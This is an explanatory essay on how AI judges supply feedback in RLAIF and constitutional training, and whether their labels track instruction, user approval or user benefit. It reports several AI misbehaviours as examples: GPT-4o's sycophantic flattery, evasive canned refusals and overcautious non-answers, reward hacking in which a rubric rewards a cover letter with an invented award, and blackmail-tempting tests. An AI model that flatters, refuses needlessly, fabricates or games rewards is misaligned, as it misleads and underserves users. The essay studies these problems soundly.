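# Do AI judges keep instruction, approval and benefit aligned? Feedback from language models in RLAIF and constitutional training

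## Instruction, approval and benefit, and why everyday requests rarely separate them

Developers build a chatbot in two broad phases. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers turn that model into an assistant, and much of the work is showing it which of two answers to the same request is better. At first people made these comparisons, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers now also use another language model, an AI judge, to compare or score the answers against written principles, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In constitutional training, the principles come from a constitution, a document that sets out how the trained model should behave.

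"Better" can mean several things, though, and three of them matter here:

- *Instruction*: what the user asked for.
- *Approval*: what the user would rate highly on reading it.
- *Benefit*: what in fact serves the user's interests.

When all three rank the same answer first, the targets coincide. When at least two of them rank the answers differently, they diverge.

The distinction has a longer history in philosophy. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI system might align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. "Instruction" here covers the first two, because it means the request as a sensible person would take it. Taking a request literally can go badly, as it did for King Midas, Gabriel's example, when he was granted the golden touch. Approval is close to revealed preference,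 which is what a person's behaviour shows they prefer, although a rating is only a small piece of behaviour. Benefit corresponds to interests, or what is best for the person "objectively speaking". Informed preferences, the ones a person would have if rational and fully informed, fall somewhere between approval and benefit. Values bring in what the system morally owes to everyone else, which is separate from whether an answer serves the user.

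Gabriel argues against stopping at revealed preferences because what people choose can differ systematically from what is good for them. They may lack information, be addicted, discount the future too steeply, or have had so little that they have learned to ask for little. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that preferences can stand in for a person's values because they carry information about them, but shouldn't be the target themselves. Aiming at benefit instead is difficult in practice. Gabriel concedes that no one can observe a person's interests directly, even if most people agree on the core of well-being (health, security, education, relationships and so on). A rating also arrives within seconds, while it may take a year to find out whether the advice was any good.

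### A cover letter and a business plan

Suppose a user pastes in a long cover letter and writes "shorten this to 250 words", and the model produces two drafts. One has 245 words and keeps the applicant's two strongest achievements, while the other has 330 words and keeps a paragraph about loving teamwork. The shorter draft follows the instruction, the user will like it more, and it probably helps the application more. A judge would therefore choose the shorter draft whether it was assessing instruction, approval or benefit.

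Suppose a user attaches a plan for a café and asks "is my business plan good?" One answer praises the concept and the menu and wishes the owner luck. The other points out that rent would take up most of the projected revenue. Many people would rate the praise more highly in the moment, but the criticism is far more useful to someone about to sign a lease. The criticism probably also follows the instruction better, since the user asked whether the plan is good, but some people who ask this want encouragement, and the wording alone doesn't show which the user wants.

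Something like this happened at scale on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Users in the trial before launch seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. The update changed several things at once and OpenAI offered only an early assessment, so the clicks are only a suspected contributor. Still, the trial users seemed to approve of a model that OpenAI later judged to be worse. Even before the update, OpenAI's guidelines discouraged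 sycophancy and called for a model that acts like a "firm sounding board", as The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode* reported, which is roughly what the café owner needs.

### How often the targets part

Most requests are more like the cover letter. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of a representative sample of conversations. *How2Everything* (2026) reports more detailed figures from the same research. People ask for specific information in 18.3% of conversations, ask the model to edit or critique text they supply in 10.6%, and ask how to do something in 8.5%. About two-thirds of writing requests are to modify, edit or translate the user's own text, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How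 People Use ChatGPT*. Relationships and personal reflection account for only 1.9% of messages.

Office requests are even plainer. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 175,274 prompts sent to Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat in one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter were requests to edit text, and requests for information and for refining content together made up almost 60%.

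These figures count topics, which are only a rough guide to whether the targets diverge. Even on a factual question, a user who can't spot an error may approve of a wrong answer. Personal advice is also more widespread than its share of messages suggests. In a survey of 121 people, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that 45% asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week, and only 12% never did. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the 1.9% figure, because many people can each send a few such messages among many others. So a fair share of users probably encounter divergence, even if few requests involve it.

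### How comparisons become behaviour

A judge's choice affects a model through training, and the standard training recipe comes from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The core of that recipe is still recognisable in 2026, but recipes now have many more stages, and some train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

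It begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the model learns to imitate them. This teaches the model to answer questions, whereas the raw text predictor might continue with more questions.

Next, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt and a labeller ranks them. Each ranking yields pairwise comparisons, each labelled with the preferred answer. Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time.

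Developers then fit a reward model to the pairs. This is a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it returns a single number, the score $r$, for any answer to any prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula links scores to labels. For answers A and B to the same prompt, it gives the probability that a labeller prefers A as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the labels in its training data as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual label. If the model gave the preferred answer 88%, the penalty is about 0.13. If it gave that answer only 12%, the penalty is about 2.13, and the scores move much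 further. A score has meaning only relative to other scores, because adding 5 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

A label also doesn't record why someone preferred an answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a real pair of answers to a user who asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking the latest sources. The user preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, but also longer, more polite and more cautious. The reward model receives only one bit of information about these differences. Over thousands of pairs, it learns whatever tends to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, and this can go wrong. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed,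 InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own guidelines had caused this, because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model in training is now the *policy*, written $\pi$: a distribution over possible answers to a prompt. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards answers with high scores. Left alone, this can drift into text that scores well and reads badly, because the score is only a proxy for what people want. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the policy maximises

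$$\text{average score} \;-\; \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The term $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and is zero when they are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Lambert derives the ideal solution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the policy ends up favouring the higher-scoring answer by 2.7 to 1 with $\beta = 1$, and by 7.4 to 1 with $\beta = 0.5$.

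An AI judge replaces the labeller in this procedure. Its prompt contains the written principles, and it either labels the pairs for a reward model or provides scores directly to the reinforcement learning step. The later steps stay the same, and the formulas apply in the same way whether the label tracks instruction, approval, benefit or something else.

Human labels did not measure a single target either. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT had not written the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a labeller might misread what a user wanted, and called their target "inferred user intention". They also had labellers prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

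### Ten requests

The following requests are invented for illustration, and the nine-to-one ratio is assumed rather than measured. Each request has two candidate answers, and the last three columns show which one each target favours.

| Request | Answer A | Answer B | Instruction | Approval | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten my cover letter to 250 words | 245 words, achievements kept | 330 words | A | A | A |
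| Translate this email into English | Two garbled sentences | Clear and complete | B | B | B |
| Summarise this meeting in five points | Five points, with the decisions | Nine points, no decisions | A | A | A |
| Fix this spreadsheet formula | Still returns an error | Works | B | B | B |
| Turn these notes into a table | A table | A paragraph | A | A | A |
| Explain compound interest to a child | Uses logarithms | Uses pocket money | B | B | B |
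| Correct the spelling here | Every error fixed | Obvious errors left | A | A | A |
| Suggest a vegetarian dinner | Includes bacon | Lentil curry | B | B | B |
| Make this message more polite | Polite, same meaning | Ruder than before | A | A | A |
| Is my business plan good? | Warm praise | Names the rent problem | B | A | B |

A judge that tracks only approval still picks the beneficial answer on nine of the ten. More generally, a judge that tracks any one of instruction, approval and benefit also picks the right answer by each of the other two on at least nine of the ten.

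This makes average agreement with human raters, a common check on AI judges, much less informative than it sounds. Suppose the raters aim at approval but sometimes make mistakes, independently of one another. For two of them to agree 73% of the time, as in the InstructGPT work, each has to pick the approved answer about 84% of the time. A judge that tracks approval perfectly will then match a given rater on 84% of requests. A judge that tracks benefit perfectly will match the rater 84% of the time on nine requests and 16% of the time on the business plan, for an average of 77%. A judge that tracks approval but picks the wrong answer at random on one request in ten also averages 77%, so average agreement can't distinguish a judge with a different target from one that makes occasional mistakes.

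Looking at business-plan requests separately would tell the judges apart. On those requests, the benefit judge agrees with raters 16% of the time, while the careless approval judge still agrees 77% of the time. A test set made up mostly of cover letters and spreadsheet formulas contains few such requests, so they have little effect on the average.

The other nine requests need checking as well. Instruction, approval and benefit all favour the same answer to each of them, so a wrong label can't be excused as a trade-off between pleasing users and helping them. A judge can still get such a request wrong, for instance by favouring the longer draft of the cover letter, and training will then push the policy towards an answer that is worse on all three counts. Since requests like these make up so much of what people ask, AI judges should at least be tested on whether they pick the answer that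 all three favour.

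## How an AI judge turns written principles into a training signal

The design that made AI judges well known comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers wanted to train an assistant to handle harmful requests well without anyone labelling answers as harmful. An AI judge compared answers for harmlessness, using a short list of written principles. People still compared answers for helpfulness, which is what matters for requests like the cover letter and other everyday work such as editing and explaining.

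The procedure has two stages. In the first, a model corrects its own answers and a new model learns to imitate the corrections. The judge is used only in the second stage.

### Critique and revision

Bai and colleagues started with a model that had been trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it would assist with almost anything. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, about a quarter written by people and the rest by a language model. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app for it.

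The same model then receives an instruction to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it generates a critique stating that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. It next receives an instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new version advises against the idea and mentions legal trouble. At this stage, a "principle" is one such pair of instructions. There are 16 of them, many very similar. Every prompt goes through four rounds of critique and revision, with one principle drawn at random for each round.

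The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Large models did about as well when they revised without writing a critique first. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so it would stay useful. This gives the second stage a better starting point, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model already sometimes writes.

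### From a principle to a label

The fine-tuned model now writes two answers to each harmful prompt. The judge, a separate language model, receives the conversation, one principle, and the two answers marked (A) and (B), followed by the words "The answer is:". The principle is again drawn at random for each comparison, this time from a set of 16 written for this stage. One of them is to choose the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". In the main design, the judge is a pretrained model that has not been trained as an assistant, so the prompt begins with a few solved examples of the task.

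The judge doesn't have to write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and Bai and colleagues read off the logarithms of the probabilities for A and B. Suppose these are −1.2 and −2.3. Undoing the logarithm gives probabilities of about 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B. The other 0.60 belongs to continuations that aren't an answer at all, so the procedure drops it and rescales the two that matter:

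$$P(A) = \frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.10} = 0.75$$

The result is a *soft label* of 75% for A and 25% for B. A human labeller would usually record only which answer they preferred.

The labels go into a preference model, which is Anthropic's name for a reward model. If $p$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that A is the better answer, the penalty for this pair with a soft label becomes

$$-0.75 \ln p \;-\; 0.25 \ln (1-p)$$

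If the preference model scores the two answers equally, the penalty is 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.56 when A leads by 1.1, where $p$ is 75%, and rises to 0.80 when A leads by 3. A soft label therefore sets a target for the gap between the scores, whereas a hard label of 100% for A would reward a bigger lead without limit. Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones in these experiments. Bai and colleagues suspect that this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it rated at 75% were better about three-quarters of the time.

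Drawing the principles at random has a similar averaging effect, so no single principle determines the final score. If one principle leads the judge to give an answer a 90% probability and another leads it to give the same answer 50%, a preference model that sees many such pairs will learn to give it about 70%. Bai and colleagues found that drawing principles at random made the preference model more robust than using one principle throughout.

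The preference model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and its scores then served as the reward in reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than earlier ones at a similar level of helpfulness. This is good evidence that an AI judge can apply principles about harm. Because people made the helpfulness comparisons, the result provides very little evidence about whether an AI judge can pick the better of two cover letters.

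### When the judge reasons first

Bai and colleagues also tried having the judge reason in writing before it answered, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. For this they replaced the pretrained judge with a model trained with RLHF to be helpful, because it wrote better reasoning.

When the judge writes out its reasoning before choosing, its labels become overconfident. The reasoning usually ends by naming the better answer, and once the judge has written "so B is less harmful", it puts nearly all its probability on B. Even a close call can come out at 99%. The fix was to clamp the labels, so that anything above 60% became 60% and anything below 40% became 40%. A looser clamp at 20% and 80% helped slightly, and the tighter one helped more. Without a clamp, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

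To match a 99% label, the preference model has to score the two answers 4.6 apart, while a 60% label needs a gap of only 0.4. Suppose the policy starts out equally likely to write either answer and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1. Ideal training would then leave it favouring the higher-scoring answer by 99 to 1 with the 4.6 gap, and by 1.5 to 1 with the 0.4 gap.

Clamping discards information. When almost every raw label is near 0% or 100%, almost every clamped label is 40% or 60%, so the labels used to train the preference model don't distinguish obvious violations from near ties. Another option is to sample several chains of reasoning for each pair and average the verdicts. In a separate test of judging accuracy, averaging over five samples gave a small further improvement, but it multiplies the computation needed for each label.

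### Judging helpfulness as well

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google used an AI judge to label helpfulness, which Constitutional AI had left to people. The judge compared pairs of summaries, as well as pairs of conversational answers for helpfulness or harmlessness. Summaries are close to the everyday requests on which instruction, approval and benefit nearly always coincide. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, then a recent model, and the policy was the smallest model in the same family.

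Lee and colleagues' prompt opens with a description of the task, which is either short, essentially a question about which answer is better, or long, resembling the instructions that human raters get. The source text and the two candidates follow, and the prompt ends with "Preferred Response=". Lee and colleagues then take the judge's log-probabilities for "1" and "2" and normalise them, much as in Constitutional AI. When they want reasoning, they call the judge twice. They first ask it to explain which summary is better in coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, then include that explanation in a second call and ask for the verdict.

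They noticed that the order of the candidates affected the label, especially with smaller judges, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge gives a summary 70% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the averaged label is 55%, a much weaker preference than in the first run. A judge that always gives 60% to whichever summary comes first ends up with a label of 50%, which teaches the reward model that the two are equally good.

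Averaging the judge's preferences over both orders only reduces errors that reverse when the order does. If the judge favours longer summaries, it favours the longer one in both runs, and the averaged label keeps that bias.

### Scoring during training

In both procedures, the judge does all its labeling before reinforcement learning begins. The reward model learns from the starting policy's answers, but the policy's answers become less like these as training continues. Lee and colleagues describe such a reward model as "stale". Developers can periodically collect new labels and refit it, but this is slow.

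Their alternative, direct RLAIF, has no reward model. Each time the policy writes an answer, the judge grades it from 1 to 10 and the grade serves as the reward. Rather than take the single most likely grade, they weight every grade by its probability:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i)$$

If the judge assigns a probability of 20% to a grade of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is 7.1. Rescaling the scores to run from −1 to 1 turns 7.1 into about 0.36. Human raters liked models trained this way at least as much as those trained through a reward model.

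The judge now scores the policy's current answers, however strange they have become, one at a time. Because the prompt contains only one answer, order can't distort the result, but the judge also has nothing to compare the answer against, so it must use a 7 consistently across thousands of unrelated requests. It also has to run throughout training, whereas a reward model trained on its labels can be much smaller and take less compute to run.

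### Rubrics

A grade of 7.1 gives no indication of what the judge rewarded. Rubrics make this more visible by splitting the grade into separate criteria, each with a weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual formula. For each criterion $k$, the judge decides only whether it holds for the answer ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$). Desirable properties have positive weights $w_k$ and undesirable ones have negative weights. The reward is

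$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

If a property has a positive weight, an answer that has the property earns that weight. If the weight is negative, an answer that lacks the property earns the weight's absolute value. Dividing the earned points by the sum of the absolute weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

Here is an invented rubric for the request to shorten a cover letter to 250 words, applied to three drafts.

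| Criterion | Weight | 245 words, faithful | 240 words, invents an award | 330 words, faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has at most 250 words | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeps the two main achievements | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adds a claim missing from the original | −2 | No | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | **1.0** | **0.8** | **0.5** |

The absolute values of the weights add up to 10. The first draft scores 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, the second scores 5 + 3 = 8, and the third scores 3 + 2 = 5.

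The judge has made no mistakes here, and the best draft ranks first. But because of the weights, the draft with a made-up award scores higher than the one that is only too long. That is a bad result for an applicant who might not notice the made-up award before sending the draft. If the third criterion had a weight of −8, the draft with the made-up award would fall to 0.50 and the long draft would rise to 0.69.

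Criteria can also be missing. In the medical and science data that Mahmoud and colleagues used, every weight was positive, so a fault could lower an answer's score only if a criterion gave credit for avoiding it.

### From scores to updates

Mahmoud and colleagues fed their rubric rewards into Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge scores all of them, and each answer's score counts only in relation to the others. GRPO computes an *advantage* for each answer:

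$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four cover letters: the three in the table and a second overlong one that also gets 0.5. The mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so the advantages are about +1.41, +0.47, −0.94 and −0.94.

Every word in an answer then inherits that answer's advantage. (Strictly these are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The update makes the words of answers with positive advantages more likely in that context and makes the words of the others less likely. To prevent one batch from moving the policy too far, GRPO limits how much a change can pay. Let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. Each token contributes

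$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ within the stated range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, there is no further gain from a token in a good answer once it has become 20% more likely, or from a token in a bad answer once it has become 20% less likely. The original method also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, as in ordinary RLHF.

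The draft with the invented award had an advantage of +0.47, so this update makes inventing an award more likely. The draft isn't good, but two of its three rivals scored worse. If all three rivals had been short, faithful drafts with rewards of 1.0, this draft's reward of 0.8 would have given it an advantage of −1.73, and the update would have made inventing an award less likely.

A judge that marks every answer 0.2 too high does no harm, because subtracting the mean removes the error, but an error that favours some answers to a prompt over others remains. Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a tiny difference in score into a large difference in advantage. If four drafts score 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, the top one has an advantage of +1.41, the same as the perfect draft in the first group. A capable policy will often write several good answers to an easy request, and their scores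 may differ only because the judge slightly prefers length or a particular phrase.

### Predicting raters or applying a text

The question developers put at the top of the judge's prompt determines what the policy learns, though the rest of the procedure stays the same. They can ask the judge to predict which answer people would prefer, which trains the policy toward approval. They can also ask which answer better fits a written text, in which case the target depends on the text and might be instruction, benefit, approval or something else.

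Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, draws a related distinction between three roles for human labellers. Under the extension model, labellers should answer as the system's designers would. A typical question is "Which best fits company policy?" Under the evidence model, labellers provide evidence about plain facts or about what the community thinks ("Do you think that most people would find this offensive?"). Under the authority model, a representative group of people decides how the system should behave. They might be asked whether the system should be able to produce a given output at all.

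When an AI judge applies a written text, its role is closest to extension, in which labellers stand in for the designers. When it predicts what raters would say, its answers are evidence about a community's preferences. Coyne points out that these roles call for different checks. It makes sense to compare labellers' answers with the designers' own if the labellers are standing in for them. That comparison is irrelevant if the answers are meant to show what a varied population prefers, and disagreement among labellers is then part of what the developers are trying to measure.

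The same holds for AI judges, which makes the procedure in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* harder to classify than it seems. The short prompt essentially asks which answer is better, without mentioning anyone's preferences. But Lee and colleagues measured their judges by how often the labels matched human choices, and they used the best-performing prompt for each task. So even a prompt about quality was chosen because it predicted the raters' choices well. Those raters were also following instructions. In the conversations about helpfulness, they were supposed to prefer the more informative and honest answer, which is a different standard from what a user would enjoy reading.

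The question a judge is asked could determine which response to the café owner's business plan it prefers. A judge asked to predict user ratings could choose the response that praises the plan, while a judge whose written principles put the user's long-term interests first could choose the one that points out the rent problem. The second judge would look inaccurate when compared with ordinary user ratings, so developers would have to check it against labels from people who had read the same principles and were trying to apply them.

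Coyne observes that the designers of Constitutional AI put some of their own preferences into the principles, but the judge determines what the words mean. Its sense of "harmful" comes from pretraining text, which may reflect careful moral thinking, common opinion or a mixture. A judge told to apply a principle may therefore fall back on what people usually say about such cases. This is especially likely with the principle about a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person", because the judge has to predict what such a person would say.

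Coyne thinks the judge's contribution might count as a form of authority. That seems doubtful for a language model that represents nobody. It is more plausible for Collective Constitutional AI, a variant he discusses in which an outside body, such as one chosen to be representative, picks the principles.

### What is known about the 2026 constitution

Since 2022, Anthropic has changed both its constitution and how it uses the document. It published the first constitution for Claude in May 2023 and described using it for self-critique and for AI feedback that picks the more harmless output, both already familiar from the research. Lambert stresses that the 2023 constitution was an input to training, with principles sampled inside the data pipeline, rather than a description of how the finished model would behave. In 2024 Anthropic added a separate stage for training Claude's character, where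 it relied on human researchers to check how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

In January 2026 a long explanatory document replaced the list of principles. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts it at over 35,000 tokens. Part of its role in training was known before it was published. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its values that was not in its instructions, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text had been part of training. A model could hardly learn to recite a document from preference labels alone, since each label is just one number, so the text itself must have been in the training data in some form.

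The document is fairly clear about its target. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, write that by helpfulness they do not mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". They list five things for Claude to attend to:

- what the person is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally
- the deeper goal behind the request
- unstated standards that the answer should meet
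- the person's right to make their own decisions
- the person's wellbeing, including their long-term flourishing

The first item on the list concerns instruction, and the second and last mostly concern benefit. The user's right to decide limits the pursuit of benefit. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can raise its concerns but should still try to do it the user's way. The list doesn't include approval, meaning how highly the user would rate the answer on reading it. A judge that applied this text faithfully would prefer an answer that tells the café owner about the rent and leaves the decision about the lease to them.

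It is much less clear whether an AI judge applies the constitution this way during training. Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including documents that help it understand the constitution, answers in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. Ranking responses is the closest of these to what the AI judge did in 2022, but the announcement does not explain how Anthropic produces the rankings or what it uses them for.

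*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account, though it is mainly about other routes. It describes training on synthetic documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The researchers also built a set of conversations in which users face ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted an answer to each, then reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. This is essentially the old critique-and-revision stage with a longer text. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of bad behaviour rose from about 1% to 19% in tests that tempted the model with options such as blackmail.

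That is impressive, but the constitution was used there to shape examples for the model to imitate, not to score its answers. Kutasov and colleagues are more cautious about scoring. In one experiment they used the preference model from Claude's RLHF to select training examples, and it did worse than a language model given a simple instruction to check for the bad behaviour. They believe this preference model, which dates from the Claude 4 period, was poorly calibrated about what was appropriate in such situations. They also list "finding a way to ensure rewards are consistent with the constitution" among the work still to be done.

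Anthropic has not disclosed which model does the ranking, what question it is asked, or whether it is given the whole constitution or only a section. It also hasn't disclosed whether the rankings train a preference model or serve as rewards in some other way. Perhaps the most important gap concerns ordinary requests, such as editing a cover letter. In 2022 people provided every helpfulness label, and Anthropic has not said what share they still provide. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of Claude's training on such requests now depends on an AI judge, or whether that judge is given the constitution.

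## The case that AI judges keep the three targets together

Defenders of AI judges claim that on everyday requests, a judge with a sensible written standard labels answers at least as well as the people it replaces, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. They argue that the policy therefore keeps learning answers that follow the instruction, please the user and serve the user's interests. Their case rests partly on how a judge works and partly on experiments with trained models.

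### One written standard

RLHF labels come from many people. One labeller of cover letters might care most about the word limit and another about tone. An AI judge applies the same principles to the first pair and the hundred-thousandth. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes RLAIF's good results to this consistency, which removes the noise, fatigue and disagreement common in crowdsourced labelling.

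Consistency probably helps less than this suggests, because training averages over many labels, which largely cancels out independent mistakes. If three raters each independently pick the better draft 84% of the time, their majority picks it 93% of the time. But a judge that favours long drafts will give the same wrong label however often developers ask it. Human feedback is often described as "high-noise, low-bias", and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes AI feedback as the opposite, with low noise and high bias.

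Defenders answer that developers can find and correct a bias more easily when the standard is in writing. As Bai and colleagues point out, RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and even when a company publishes them, nobody can work out their collective effect on the model. Anyone can read a short list of principles. Developers can also edit the list and have the judge relabel the answers without recruiting people. And they can direct the judge to consider things a paid rater has little reason to think about, such as whether the café owner will still be able to pay the rent in a year.

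When Bai and colleagues trained their assistant for too long, it became harsh with users or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valued" in reply to a question about racism. They rewrote some of the principles to steer the judge away from accusatory and over-reactive answers, and the assistant seemed to improve, although they didn't measure by how much.

Better evidence on the effect of clearer rules comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), all three PhD students, classified the same texts as 13 language models, using the same written codebooks. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one task, agreement among the students was only about 0.27. After they added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, it rose to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and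 0.64 agreement with the students. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions. Classifying a text is simpler than choosing the better of two answers, but a rubric guides judgments in much the same way as a codebook, so clearer rubrics should help AI judges too.

Even when rules are readable, judges can apply them differently. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, wrote rules to stop chatbots from encouraging unhealthy attachment and gave them to judges from three companies. One rule forbids "engagement hooks", tactics that prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for. On the same answers, GPT-5.4 found violations in 79.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 49.3%. The researchers had revised the wording until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading, so another judge might need different wording.

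*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI alignment to the work of court judges, who apply published rules and precedents but have to balance competing interests when these don't decide the case. To predict an AI judge's verdicts, developers therefore need a record of its past decisions as well as its principles. Length also matters, because few users will read a 35,000-token constitution, although a developer's staff can.

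### The founding results

In the Constitutional AI experiments, crowdworkers wrote messages to an assistant, received two replies from different models at each step, and chose one. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness and used them to calculate Elo scores for the models. Only differences between Elo scores matter, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

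The models trained with AI feedback scored highest on harmlessness, followed by the model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, then the model trained only to imitate its own revisions, and finally the model trained on human labels for helpfulness alone. The AI-feedback models lost little helpfulness in exchange. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, the resulting model was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

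Evasive answers also became much rarer. The model trained on human harmlessness labels often gave canned replies to sensitive questions, such as "I can't answer that". The models trained with AI feedback were "virtually never evasive" and usually explained their objections. Defenders can fairly count this as an improvement on all three targets, at least for legitimate questions, because someone who gets a canned refusal does not get what they asked for and is neither pleased nor helped.

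However, a change in instructions confounds this comparison of human and AI labellers. The crowdworkers who labelled the original training data were asked only to choose the more harmless reply, and a refusal is harmless. For the final comparisons, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. They suspect that the older labels had taught the human-feedback model to be evasive, and they graded it under the newer instruction. People labelling under that instruction might have produced a less evasive model too. The episode does support the argument for written principles, because the researchers could give the AI judge a new standard by writing it down, whereas the old human labels still reflected the old one.

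Lee and colleagues directly compared human and AI labels by training one policy on each, starting from the same model. They asked human raters to rank the answers by quality and to assess each answer separately for harmlessness.

| Human raters' verdict | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred its summaries to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Preferred its helpful replies to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
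| Rated its replies harmless | 76% | 88% |

The starting model's replies were harmless 64% of the time. When raters compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred the AI-feedback policy 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. Both policies wrote longer answers than the starting model, but they still beat it after a correction for length.

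Even with the best prompt, the AI judge matched the human choice on only 69% of the helpfulness pairs. The policy could still do as well as one trained on human labels because scattered mistakes mostly cancel out, as they do with human raters. This is probably the most encouraging part of the result for defenders of AI judges, since a judge doesn't have to get every cover letter right.

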